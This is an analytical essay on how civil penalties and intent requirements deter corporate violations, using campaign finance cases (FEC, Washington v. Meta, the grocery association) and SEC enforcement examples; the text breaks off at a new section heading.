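A company may avoid creating documents because they can be used to prove intent. Suppose a company suspects a fault in its reporting. An internal review would prevent one future violation, but it would also uncover one already under way. Because correcting the existing violation would take weeks, the review memo would raise the chance of proving intent for it from 0.2 to 0.8. If a fine requires proof of intent, then with the figures used above, preventing the future violation would save the company $100,000 in expected penalties, while the memo would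 add $300,000. The company would therefore expect to pay $200,000 less in penalties if it skipped the review.

If the base penalty triples for intent, the review saves $700,000 and the memo costs $600,000, so the company gains only $100,000 by doing the review. Under a flat $1 million penalty for any violation, the review saves $500,000 and the memo costs nothing. If the law multiplied the penalty by ten for intent, the review would save $1.4 million but the memo would cost $2.7 million. Large multiples for intent are therefore risky, because they can make the review a net loss.

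These calculations assume that the state obtains the memo. Companies often run sensitive reviews through their lawyers so that legal privilege keeps the results confidential, and some tell staff to phone instead of writing. The rule on deliberate ignorance is meant to stop companies from benefiting by not looking, and it helps when someone received a clear warning and set it aside. But it is hard to prove that a company chose not to ask, because the evidence would be the absence of a review.

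### What "wilful" and "knowing" mean in civil law

How much the state must prove depends on how a law defines "willful", and the Communications Act requires the least proof. *Administrative sanctions* in the U.S. Code defines "willful" as the "conscious and deliberate" commission or omission of an act, whether or not anyone intended to break a rule. A broadcaster that chose to transmit at a certain power acted wilfully even if it honestly believed that power was legal. Congress wrote this definition for the section on revoking licences, but the FCC has long applied it to fines as well. The FCC can also fine a company for a "repeated" violation, which means one that occurs more than once or continues for more than one day. A company that overlooked a deadline and filed a month late might not have acted wilfully, but its violation would still count as repeated. The FCC therefore works under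 something close to strict liability, even though the statute appears to require intent.

*Safeco v. Burr* set a higher bar for proving intent. Safeco, an insurer, used credit reports to price new policies and did not tell customers when a report counted against them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice when a credit report leads to an "increase" in a charge, and Safeco reasoned that a first price cannot be an increase. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Supreme Court rejected this reading but held that Safeco had not been reckless, because its reading was "not objectively unreasonable". The statute's text offered some support for it, a district judge had agreed with it, and no appeals court had ruled on the point. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had given no authoritative guidance. Its staff had taken the opposite view in a letter to an insurance lawyer, but that letter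 was explicitly informal and not binding.

The Court added in a footnote that a company's bad faith makes no difference if its reading of the law was reasonable. This rule is generous to a well-funded defendant, which could believe it was breaking the law and still escape a penalty because its lawyers found a reasonable argument. The Court left open whether relying in good faith on legal advice is a defence in itself.

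After *SuperValu* (2023), a company cannot avoid liability under the False Claims Act merely by offering a reasonable reading of the rules that it did not itself believe. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes, and whistleblowers accused the SuperValu chain of reporting its full retail prices when it was charging many customers less. The appeals court followed *Safeco* and asked only whether the company's reading of the phrase was reasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held that knowledge depends on what the defendant itself believed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* (2023). SCOTUSblog quotes Justice Thomas's distinction between a company that made an honest mistake and one that could point out that "other people might make an honest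 mistake". *Safeco* still governs credit reporting, because the False Claims Act is mainly a law against fraud and uses a different standard. McDermott Will & Emery's *SuperValu* notes that the ruling does not address a company that honestly held a reasonable view that a court later rejected.

The ruling made it easier to prove knowledge, the hard part of this case, but the whistleblowers have collected nothing so far. In March 2025 a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the government had lost no money. The judge had told the jury that liability required both knowledge and a loss, according to Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025), so the company won. The whistleblowers then asked for the penalties that the Act sets for each false claim even without a loss, and JD Supra's *SuperValu* reports that the trial court refused. The appeals court has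 since heard their appeal, and one judge called the penalties, which could run to billions of dollars, "mind-boggling", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Mulls FCA Penalties For SuperValu Without Damages*.

### The case for requiring intent

The strong arguments for intent requirements are about fairness and have little to do with protecting rich companies. A company that reads an unclear rule carefully, takes advice and still gets it wrong has done nothing most people would call blameworthy. A civil penalty also publicly accuses the company of wrongdoing, which can lead to the loss of contracts or licences. In *Safeco*, for example, it would have been odd to punish an insurer as a deliberate offender for a reading of the law that had just convinced a federal judge.

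Vague rules make the problem worse, and they can also make companies too careful. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the FTC, modelled a company that decides how much risk to impose on others without knowing exactly how much a court will allow. If the court finds the risk too high, the company must pay for all the harm. Reducing the risk a little then lowers both the amount the company would owe and the chance that it has to pay.

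Suppose the company is at the level of risk that is best for society, where it causes $10 million of expected harm and has an even chance of being held liable. Reducing the risk by one step would cost it $1 million in profit and reduce the expected harm by $1 million. The reduction in harm saves the company $500,000 on average, since it pays only half the time. If the step also cuts the chance of liability by ten percentage points, the company saves another $1 million, for a total of $1.5 million, and will be too cautious. If the step cuts the chance by only two points, the total saving is $700,000, and the company will take too much risk. Uncertainty about liability can therefore lead a company to take too much or too little risk, even when courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

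An intent requirement mostly removes the pressure to be cautious, because a company that is trying to comply has little to fear if a court draws the line in an unexpected place. This matters most for rules on activities that are useful in themselves, such as lending or medical research. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk-averse defendants are more prone to overcomply, and a manager who could be fined personally is more likely to be risk-averse than a company with thousands of shareholders. A later paper by Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, summarised in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), found that legal uncertainty harms firms when regulators are more likely to pursue the worst offenders, as most regulators would say they are.

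However, the argument from excessive caution depends on large penalties. If the company faced a flat fine of $1 million instead of full damages, cutting its chance of liability by ten percentage points would save it only $100,000 in expected fines and cost it $1 million in profit. Under Calfee and Craswell's formula, the right flat fine in this example is $10 million, the harm avoided by the step divided by the change in the chance of liability. A company that can easily pay a capped fine is unlikely to be too cautious because of it.

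Their formula also corrects the rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of paying. Here that rule would give a fine of $20 million, twice the correct amount. The two formulas agree only when the company has just two options, such as filing a report or not filing it. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) later reached a similar conclusion for other kinds of enforcement, finding that the best penalty was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than the usual rule implies.

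Intent requirements can also direct scarce enforcement staff towards the worst offenders. An agency that must prove knowledge won't spend its year on clerical errors, which are otherwise easy to prove and raise its case count. But an agency can set the same priorities without a statute, and an intent requirement rules out the easier case it might want to bring against a serious offender whose intent it cannot prove. The argument for a requirement is stronger when the legislature doesn't trust the agency, because a written rule constrains officials who would otherwise use trivial violations to harass a company they disliked.

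The law can provide most of these benefits without requiring intent. A court that can impose "up to" $1 million can fine a company $5,000 for an honest mistake, and a legislature can reserve the heavy penalties for deliberate violations. This relies on officials using their discretion well, and a small firm may still pay an undeserved fine because it can't afford to contest it. Well-funded companies, by contrast, suffer least from a small undeserved fine and gain most from having intent as an extra element to contest.

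### Which standard suits which duty

Strict liability works best for filing duties, because a company either files by a clear deadline or doesn't, and the state can prove a missed deadline from the dates. A modest penalty for honest mistakes gives the company a reason to set up reminders and check them. The penalty should be larger for intentional violations, since a company that withholds a report on purpose probably has more to gain. Strict liability works less well when the deadline runs from the discovery of an event, as California's does for AI incidents, because a company can then benefit from not looking. Starting the deadline when the company should reasonably have discovered the event would reduce that benefit.

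Choosing a standard is harder for accuracy duties, because a company that fears a fine for every error will say as little as it can. Strict liability is fair for facts that the company can check, such as the size of a donation or a date. Negligence is a better standard for judgements and forecasts, with a defence for statements that the company honestly and reasonably believed. Fines for knowing falsehoods should be much larger, because those bring the company a real gain. US securities law goes further than negligence and treats a false statement as fraud only if there was scienter, which is roughly an intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. A company that later discovers an error should have a strict duty to correct it within a fixed time, which turns part of the accuracy duty into a filing duty.

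Conduct duties, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions, often already require proof of fault. To show that a company failed to take reasonable care, the state must prove negligence, so a penalty for any violation is fairer than it sounds. GDPR fines similarly require at least negligence. If the law also requires recklessness or knowledge, the state must prove both that the precautions were unreasonable and that someone at the company realised it. That may be justified for the first few years of a new and vague duty, while nobody can say with confidence what it requires. The regulator can shorten that period by publishing binding guidance, because a defence like Safeco's becomes much weaker once an authority has ruled out the company's reading of the law. An informal letter from the regulator's staff would not be enough to weaken the defence in this way.

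## What does campaign finance enforcement show?

Campaign finance law uses both designs compared above. US federal law sets a base penalty for any violation and a higher one for deliberate violations. Since 2000 it has also had a separate scheme of small fines for late reports, which apply regardless of intent. Washington State has twice used its power to triple penalties against organisations that could easily pay. Because profit is seldom the motive for breaking campaign finance rules, the gain is harder to quantify than in the earlier examples.

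### The federal penalty scale

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on donations, spending and reporting in federal elections. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30109. Enforcement*, the maximum civil penalty depends on the amount involved and on whether the violation was "knowing and willful". Congress added fixed amounts so that violations involving little money can still be costly, and the FEC adjusts those for inflation. The table uses the current amounts, from the eCFR's *§ 111.24 Civil Penalties*, for a small violation and a large one.

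| Violation | Maximum penalty | If $5,000 is involved | If $1 million is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, whatever the state of mind | The greater of $24,885 or the sum involved | $24,885 | $1 million |
| Knowing and wilful | The greater of $53,088 or twice the sum involved | $53,088 | $2 million |
| Knowing and wilful donation in another person's name | The greater of $84,852 or ten times the sum involved, with a minimum of three times the sum | $15,000 to $84,852 | $3 million to $10 million |

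An executive who has ten employees donate $5,000 each and then reimburses them is making donations in other people's names. The public record shows ten small donors, but not that the money came from the executive.

The FEC set these amounts in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025). They still apply because a government shutdown stopped officials from compiling the October 2025 price data needed for the next adjustment. Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 levels in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

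For large violations, penalties are a multiple of the money involved. If getting $1 million into a race illegally is worth $1 million to a donor, the base tier offsets that gain only if the donor is certain to pay. A penalty of ten times the sum offsets it whenever the chance of paying is above one in ten. But the FEC can use the steeper tiers only when it can show a knowing and wilful violation.

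### Four votes

The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to find reason to believe that someone broke the law, which it must do before it investigates. It also needs four votes to find probable cause, to approve a settlement and to sue. Except under its scheme for late reports, it can't impose a penalty by itself. It has to spend at least 30 days trying to reach a settlement (15 if an election is close), and if that fails, it must persuade a court to impose a penalty.

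At least one member of each party therefore has to agree at every stage, and a case can end without a penalty at each vote. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, criticized the results in *Dysfunction and Deadlock*, which she published on leaving in 2017. By Ravel's count, commissioners deadlocked on about 3% of substantive enforcement votes in cases closed in 2006 and on about 30% in 2016. Annual civil penalties fell from about $5.5 million to about $600,000 over the same decade. Republican commissioners disputed the diagnosis and argued that they were blocking weak cases. Either way, a well-advised committee had good reason to expect less trouble in 2016 than in 2006.

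Since then the FEC has gone long periods without the four members it needs for a quorum. It lacked a quorum for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020, and lost it again at the end of April 2025. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day* that only two commissioners remained, ahead of what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record. A Senate committee approved two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December on a package of more than 100 nominations, including theirs (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). If it confirms both, the FEC will have exactly four members, and any one of them will be able to block a penalty.

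A committee that broke the law in 2026 could still be penalized. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a new commission could pursue the case, though it would start with a large backlog. The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and wilful violations without waiting for the FEC. Anyone who files a complaint can also sue the FEC if it does nothing for 120 days. If the court finds the inaction unlawful and the FEC still doesn't act within 30 days, the complainant may sue the offender directly. This route is slow, and the complainant has to pay for it.

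### How fines compare with the money

Findings of knowing and wilful violations are uncommon, but exactly how uncommon is hard to say because most cases settle, and the two sides can bargain over the state of mind as well as the amount. The penalty scale probably pushes them towards leaving out the finding. A knowing and wilful donation in another's name carries a minimum penalty of three times the sum, so once the FEC makes that finding on a $1 million donation, it can't settle for less than $3 million. Commissioners who want a quick settlement at $300,000 have to describe the violation as less than knowing and wilful.

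Penalties in some of the better-known settlements have ranged from $8,000 to $3.8 million. In 2006 the mortgage company Freddie Mac paid $3.8 million, then a record, over fundraising events that had brought in about $1.7 million for candidates. In 2019 a committee that had supported Jeb Bush for president paid $390,000 for taking $1.3 million from a company owned by Chinese nationals, and the company paid $550,000. In 2022 the Democratic National Committee paid $105,000 for reporting about $849,000 in payments for opposition research as legal services, and Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign paid $8,000 for doing the same with about $175,000.

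As a share of the money involved, those fines range from more than 200% for Freddie Mac to about 5% for the Clinton campaign. Because these are the cases that made the news, they can't be used to estimate an average fine. They do show that the FEC can settle for far less than even the base-tier maximum, which would have allowed a fine equal to the whole sum. The FEC may well have thought 5% was about right for the Clinton campaign's misreported payment, which did less damage than a foreign donation.

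### Small fines for late reports

In 1999, Congress authorised what became the Administrative Fine Program, which covers committees that file their regular financial reports late or not at all. Instead of negotiating, the FEC looks up the fine in a published schedule, notifies the committee and hears any objection. The committee then has 30 days to ask a court to review the result.

For a late report, the formula is:

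fine = (base amount + daily amount × days late) × (1 + 0.25 × number of earlier violations)

The base and daily amounts rise with the money that passed through the committee in the period, and they are higher for reports due just before an election. With a hypothetical base of $1,000 and daily amount of $100, a committee that files ten days late owes $2,000, or $3,000 if it has two earlier violations. Intent is not a factor in the formula. Under the rules, inexperienced staff, illness and a crash of the committee's own computers are expressly not valid excuses. A committee can avoid the fine if events it couldn't reasonably have foreseen stopped it from filing and it files within 24 hours of their ending.

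The FEC is almost certain to detect a late or missing report, because it knows who has to report and when, and it can prove the violation in minutes. By the test set out earlier, a fine of a few thousand dollars is large enough if the committee only saves its treasurer a weekend's work, but much too small if it wants to hide a large donor until after polling day. For that case, the law also requires the FEC to publish, before the election, the names of candidates' committees that fail to file certain pre-election reports and don't respond to a warning within four business days.

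When asking Congress to renew the programme, the FEC has reported that late and missing reports generally fell after the fines began. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the fines caused the fall, because the comparison is between the same kind of committee before and after 2000, with no group exempt from the fines. In January 2001, only months after the programme started, the FEC made electronic filing compulsory for committees handling more than $50,000, and filing software makes it easier to report on time. The 2002 campaign finance act also changed the reporting schedule.

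Senate candidates offer a better test. They were subject to the fines but filed on paper until 2018, so a fall in their lateness after 2000 would suggest that the fines, or at least something other than the software, caused it. Researchers could also compare committees just above and just below the activity levels at which the fine increases. Until someone does that work, the programme is good evidence that an agency can cheaply administer a penalty without an intent requirement, but only weak evidence of how much such a penalty deters.

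The formula saves staff time and argument, but the FEC still can't apply it without a quorum. The statute makes each fine depend on the same reason-to-believe finding as an ordinary case, which takes four votes.

### The Grocery Manufacturers Association

In 2013 voters in Washington State considered Initiative 522, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group whose members included PepsiCo, Nestlé USA and Coca-Cola, collected more than $14 million from its members in a special account and spent about $11 million of it against the initiative. Public records listed the association as the donor. The association had not registered as a political committee, so it had not reported which companies had paid.

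The state sued in October 2013, a few weeks before the vote. The suit and the prospect of a court order led the association to register and name its donors in time to inform voters. The initiative lost by about two percentage points. The two sides argued over the penalty for another eight years.

The trial court set the penalty at $6 million and tripled it to $18 million because it found the violation intentional. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, the association had set out to "shield individual companies from public disclosure and possible criticism". Few companies write down their motives so plainly, and the state had to obtain the association's internal records to find this one.

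An appeals court nevertheless threw out the tripling because, in its view, the judge had used the wrong test for intent. In *Washington v. Grocery Mfrs. Ass'n* (2020), the Washington Supreme Court held that the test was right, reinstated the tripling, and sent the case back for a ruling on whether $18 million was an unconstitutionally excessive fine. The appeals court then unanimously upheld the full amount. When the case returned to the Supreme Court, the association argued that hiding the names had done little harm, since everybody knew that grocery companies opposed the measure. González (2022), writing for the majority in *State of Washington v. Grocery Manufacturers Association*, rejected that argument because voters are entitled to know the names of those who pay. The court upheld the fine by five votes to four, as Brunner (2022) reported in *WA Supreme Court upholds $18M campaign finance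 fine against grocery industry group*.

The association asked the US Supreme Court to review the $18 million judgment, and in March 2022 it settled for $9 million and an apology. Shoreline Area News (2022) reported that $6 million, the penalty before tripling, went to the state and $3 million went to charities that feed people in Washington. The settlement therefore kept $3 million of the $12 million that the finding of intent had added. The attorney general gave up half of a judgment that the state's highest court had upheld, presumably because the state could have lost all of it in a further appeal.

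The association paid the $9 million more than eight years after the violation. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, that was worth about $4 million in 2013, or 37 cents for each dollar spent while the donors were hidden. The companies whose names it had hidden faced no penalty of their own. Whether they saved money overall depends on what labelling would have cost them, which the court record doesn't settle.

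If the same money had gone into a federal race and the FEC had found a knowing and wilful donation in another's name, the minimum penalty would have been $33 million. Washington State's maximum, more than $43 million, was also higher than the penalty the court imposed. But the state had an advantage over the FEC because its elected attorney general could bring the case without persuading a member of the other party.

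### Washington v. Meta

The second case involves a much richer defendant and a much less dramatic violation. Washington State requires sellers of political advertising to keep records on each advert and show them to anyone who asks. In 2018 the state's regulator, the Public Disclosure Commission, specified that digital platforms' records had to include the audience each advert targeted and the number of times people saw it.

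Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid a $200,000 penalty in December 2018 for incomplete answers to two earlier requests. It then announced that it would stop taking adverts about Washington's state and local elections, but its screening kept missing some. Between 2019 and 2021 a journalist and two other people sent Meta 12 requests for records, and its answers were incomplete again. Its public Ad Library showed the buyer's name and an approximate price, but left out the buyer's street address, the exact cost, the payment details, the targeted audience and the exact number of views.

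Meta admitted that its answers broke the rules. The trial court found 411 adverts with missing information and counted each twice, for 822 violations, because the third requester had asked for every political advert since 2016. It fined Meta the maximum of $10,000 per violation and tripled the total because it found the violations intentional, which brought the penalty to $24.66 million. It also tripled the state's legal costs to $10.5 million. The total judgment was $35.2 million, less than three hours of Meta's 2022 revenue.

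Almost all of that depends on the unit of violation, as these totals for the penalty alone show.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty after tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Each request, as Meta argued | 12 | $360,000 |
| Each advert | 411 | $12.33 million |
| Each advert in each request, as the trial court held | 822 | $24.66 million |

The third request covered at least 1,600 adverts, and the trial court could have imposed a penalty above $60 million by counting all of them.

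On 18 June 2026, the Washington Supreme Court left the judgment in place in *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Three justices would have upheld everything. Three others, led by Justice Mungia, would have reduced the penalty by counting each advert only once. The remaining three accepted the trial court's way of counting but thought the total unconstitutionally excessive, since Meta had published most of the information and had not hidden anyone's identity. Six of the nine justices therefore objected to the amount, but no majority agreed on a reason, so the original penalty stood.

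Meta's case shows how a small first penalty can help prove intent later. The state proved intent without a trial because Meta had already paid a penalty for the same kind of failure and conceded that it was able to comply. The three justices who would have upheld the ruling in full called Meta a "willful repeat offender with vast resources". Washington's law lets a judge consider a violator's resources, compliance history and good faith when choosing an amount up to $10,000, so a judge could fine Meta more than a small print shop under the same cap.

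Delay has also helped Meta less than it usually helps a defendant. The penalty carries 12% interest a year, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. That is almost $3 million annually, which roughly cancels what Meta would gain by paying late, assuming a 10% discount rate.

The $200,000 penalty did not lead Meta to answer later requests in full. Meta says the rules are so burdensome that carrying the adverts makes no financial sense, and its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) lists Google among the companies that also stopped carrying them. The platforms responded to the law mostly by leaving the market, so the public gets neither the adverts nor the records. The rules and the cost of complying with them probably drove that decision more than the fine did, because the ban followed the new rules within weeks and the large penalty came almost four years later.

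Nobody can check whether $24.66 million exceeds what Meta saved, because Meta never gave a figure. After more than two years of exchanging evidence, its expert said parts of the burden could not be quantified precisely. The state's expert thought changing the Ad Library would be the cheapest way to comply, and Meta had already built versions of it for particular countries. Meta also faced little risk of a fine on each advert, because it could be fined for withholding a record only after somebody asked for it, and only three people asked in those years.

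In October 2026 a state judge suspended the order requiring "full compliance" while Meta seeks review, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*. On 13 November Meta asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Its petition raises only the free speech question and doesn't challenge the size of the fine, though it calls the $35 million "astonishing". If the Court took the case and ruled for Meta, the whole judgment would lose its legal basis. If it declines, the judgment stands. The penalty is believed to be the largest for campaign finance violations in US history, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026).

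### California asks for the money itself

California had dealt with hidden donors on a similar scale a year before the grocery case. In October 2012 an Arizona group called Americans for Responsible Leadership gave $11 million to a California committee fighting a tax increase and supporting a measure to limit unions' political spending. The state's regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, sued for an immediate audit. The day before the election, the group admitted that it was passing the money on for someone else. The money had come from another non-profit, the Center to Protect Patient Rights, which had received it from a third. The individual donors stayed anonymous, and the groups that had paid lost on both measures.

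A year later the two non-profits settled for $1 million, which also covered a second chain of payments worth about $4 million. The settlement was roughly 7% of the $15 million they had moved, and it described the failure as inadvertent or, at worst, negligent. That is a generous description of an organisation that routes money through several intermediaries, but a defendant with good lawyers can obtain such terms in exchange for paying promptly.

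California law requires a committee that receives a donation made in a false name to pay the amount to the state, whether or not it knew. In this case, the regulator demanded the full $15 million from the two committees that had received it. The rule works like disgorgement without any need to prove intent, and it gives committees a reason to ask where a large donation came from before they accept it. But a campaign committee normally spends everything it has by election day, so it may have no money left if the demand arrives a year later. The rule would be stronger if the state could freeze a suspicious donation during the campaign.

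In a 2016 federal case, three groups funded by the same Center paid the FEC a combined $233,000 for not disclosing it as the source of money for adverts in the 2010 elections. The Center had given them many millions of dollars.

### Adverts made with AI

Several states now require a label on political adverts that use AI-generated images or voices, but the fines are often very small. Wisconsin's 2024 law sets a forfeiture of up to $1,000 per violation. Michigan's maximum is $250 for a first violation and $1,000 for later ones. Washington is stricter with platforms, which must disclose information about the AI tools they supply for making synthetic media in an advert. A platform that withholds this information faces the same $10,000 per advert as in Meta's case, or three times that if it does so intentionally.

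Political committees funded by the AI industry have much larger budgets. Leading the Future, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Wisconsin would have to prove 125,000 separate violations to collect that much. Anthropic, on the other side of the argument over regulation, gave $20 million to the group Public First Action. These budgets illustrate what a well-funded political advertiser can afford, but they are not evidence that the committees have left off a label or broken any other rule.

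Adding a label costs almost nothing, but an advertiser could worry that viewers will trust a labelled advert less. Suppose a committee spends $500,000 showing one video and expects a label to reduce the video's effect by 5%. Leaving the label off is then worth $25,000 to the committee. If the law counts the video as one violation, a $1,000 fine is too small to deter the committee, even if the state catches every offender. If the law counts each broadcast as a violation, the fines for 25 showings cancel the gain, provided the committee is certain to pay.

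A fine also comes after the vote. In the grocery case, voters learned the donors' names because the state sued while the campaign was still running, and an order to label or withdraw a misleading video could work the same way. Such orders raise free speech problems more readily than fines for missing paperwork do. A 2024 California law let people ask a court to stop the spread of deceptive AI-made election material, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025.

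## What does securities enforcement show?

Share trading is a better test than elections of whether fines outweigh the gains from breaking the rules, because the profit from a violation is often measurable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must prove a guilty state of mind in fraud cases, but not in cases over late or missing paperwork. It can also ask a court for a penalty as large as the offender's gain, an option the state AI laws don't offer.

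### Three tiers and the gain

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US law on share trading and company reporting, sets three tiers of civil penalty in court cases. The fixed maximums below come from the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) and still apply because the SEC, like the FEC, cancelled its 2026 adjustment.

| Tier | What the SEC must prove | Fixed maximum for a person | Fixed maximum for a company |
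|---|---|---|---|
| First | Any violation | About $12,000 | About $118,000 |
| Second | Fraud, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule | About $118,000 | About $591,000 |
| Third | The same, plus large losses to others or a serious risk of them | About $236,000 | About $1.18 million |

For each violation, a court can impose a penalty of up to a fixed amount or the offender's gross gain, whichever is greater, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire explained in *SEC v. Smith*. A company that made $5 million by filing a report late could face a $5 million penalty in the first tier, which requires no proof of fault. For cases that the SEC decides itself, the Act's text on GovInfo sets only fixed sums. Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC can no longer impose contested fraud penalties in its own proceedings.

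Companies can owe disgorgement on top of the penalty, and since *Liu v. SEC* (2020) courts have generally limited it to the offender's net profit. The company in the example could pay a $5 million penalty and $5 million in disgorgement, for a total of twice its gain. Under the condition p × F ≥ G, that total deters the company if it expects to pay at least half the time.

### When the SEC must prove scienter

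A fraud charge under the Exchange Act requires scienter, which the Supreme Court defined in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The head of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to invest in high-yield accounts that didn't exist, and hid the fraud partly by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that a careful audit would have uncovered the mail rule. The Court held that carelessness was not enough for liability. It left open whether recklessness was enough, and the appeals courts have since held that it is.

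*Aaron v. SEC* (1980) applied the same requirement to cases that the SEC brings, but it read Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the sale of securities, differently. The SEC must prove scienter under the first of the section's three parts, which bans schemes to defraud. The second part bans obtaining money through untrue statements, and the third bans practices that "operate" as a fraud on the buyer. Negligence is enough for both. The Court reasoned that a scheme implies a plan, while a practice can operate as a fraud whatever anyone intended.

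The choice of charge can decide a case. In 2025 the SEC told a Massachusetts jury that Jeffrey Cutter, an investment adviser, had recommended insurance products without properly disclosing the commission they paid. The jury found Cutter liable under one provision of the advisers' statute but not another, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC won on the provision that requires only negligence and lost on the one that requires scienter.

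Many violations of filing and record-keeping rules require no proof of a state of mind, including the rules on reports of large shareholdings, directors' reports of their own trades, and the records brokers must keep. Securities law therefore requires intent for the most serious charges and treats it as an aggravating factor for the rest, since a deliberate or reckless late filing can move from the first penalty tier to the second.

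### Fines for late ownership reports

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares must disclose it, now within five business days, and directors must report most of their own trades within two business days. The SEC receives every report and can use software to find late ones by comparing the filing date with the trade date. In September 2024 it settled late-filing charges against 23 investors and insiders, and charges against two companies that had contributed to their insiders' late filings. The penalties totaled more than $3.8 million (SEC, 2024), and Alphabet and Goldman Sachs were among those charged.

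Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement sweep targeting late beneficial ownership and insider transaction reports* (2024) reports penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 for individuals and $40,000 to $750,000 for companies. The $750,000 penalty covered 35 late reports of share portfolios and several late reports of trades, according to Mondaq's *Continued SEC Enforcement Sweep Leads to $3.8 Million in Penalties* (2024), so it came to less than $21,500 a report. One insider had filed 121 reports late, and a $200,000 penalty would have come to about $1,650 for each.

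These amounts are probably large enough to deter ordinary lateness, which saves little more than some clerical work, if the offender expects to pay them. But the SEC doesn't bring a case over every late report it detects. Davis Polk lists earlier rounds of cases in 2014, 2015, 2020 and 2023, with 34 insiders and companies in 2014 and 11 in 2023. An occasional late filer could reasonably expect the SEC to take no action.

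Late filing has continued through ten years of SEC sweeps. The number of cases is a poor measure of whether it has become rarer, because that number depends on how hard the SEC looks. The share of reports filed on time each year would be a better measure, and researchers could calculate much of it from public filings, which give the dates of each trade and report.

### Messages that firms failed to keep

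Brokers and investment advisers must keep their business messages so that regulators can read them later. For years, staff at most of the large Wall Street firms also discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones, which the firms didn't record. In December 2021 the SEC fined a JPMorgan subsidiary $125 million for this, and in September 2022 it fined several large firms a combined $1.1 billion. Between October 2021 and its change of leadership in 2025, the SEC brought 95 such actions against more than 100 firms, with penalties totaling $2.3 billion, or about $24 million per action.

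The SEC could collect these fines without proving what the missing messages contained or that any firm had meant to lose them. Supervisors had often texted too, so the firms had little to contest. The fines were also large compared with the likely gain, which was mostly convenience and savings on software to archive messages.

Firms changed at least their procedures in response to the fines. Many hired outside consultants to review their systems, as their settlements required. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had docked the pay of employees who broke the rule, in some cases by more than $1 million each. Corporate fines often don't reach the people who chose to break a rule. It is harder to tell how many bankers still text clients privately, because someone who switches to phone calls or disappearing messages looks compliant.

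The SEC's current leadership has repudiated these cases. In its fiscal 2025 results, reprinted by CLS Blue Sky Blog, the agency said that the cases "identified no direct investor harm" and reflected a bias towards volume. That criticism is fair when the missing messages are trivial. But regulators use the same records to prove intent in fraud cases, so a firm that fails to keep them is also less likely to lose a case that depends on what its staff knew.

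### The $20 million tweet

On 7 August 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that he could take the company private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. The SEC sued him for fraud, alleging that he had not even discussed specific terms with any investor. Two days later, according to the SEC (2018), Musk and Tesla each agreed to pay $20 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Musk also gave up the chairmanship for three years, and Tesla had to add two independent directors and oversee Musk's public statements. The SEC charged Tesla with having no procedures for checking the tweets, a violation that requires no intent, yet Tesla paid the same fine as Musk.

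A month later Musk tweeted that the fine had been "worth it", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Musk Says Tweet That Cost Him $20 Million Was 'Worth It'* (2018). The remark, often quoted as proof that rich people treat fines as a price, is poor evidence of how anyone weighed the risk beforehand because it was a joke made after the event. The fine was small for Musk, at less than 0.1% of his net worth according to Quartz's *Musk's SEC fine cost even less than a slap on the wrist* (2018), but it's hard to say what he gained from the tweet that led to it.

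Tesla's share price fell sharply on the Friday after the SEC sued Elon Musk. *Elon Musk's SEC Settlement Is Sending Tesla Shares Through the Roof* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the shares rose more than 15% before trading opened on the Monday after the settlement. Tesla was worth about $45 billion at the time, so investors valued the settlement at almost $7 billion, while the two fines totaled $40 million. The SEC had asked the court to bar Musk from running any listed company, and investors were evidently relieved that he could stay on as chief executive. The threat of losing him had lowered Tesla's value by more than 150 times the amount of the fines.

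The SEC went back to court in February 2019, asking the judge to hold Musk in contempt of the settlement for tweeting about production without approval from Tesla's lawyers. The two sides agreed on a clearer list of subjects that needed approval, and Musk paid no further fine.

### Eleven days late on Twitter

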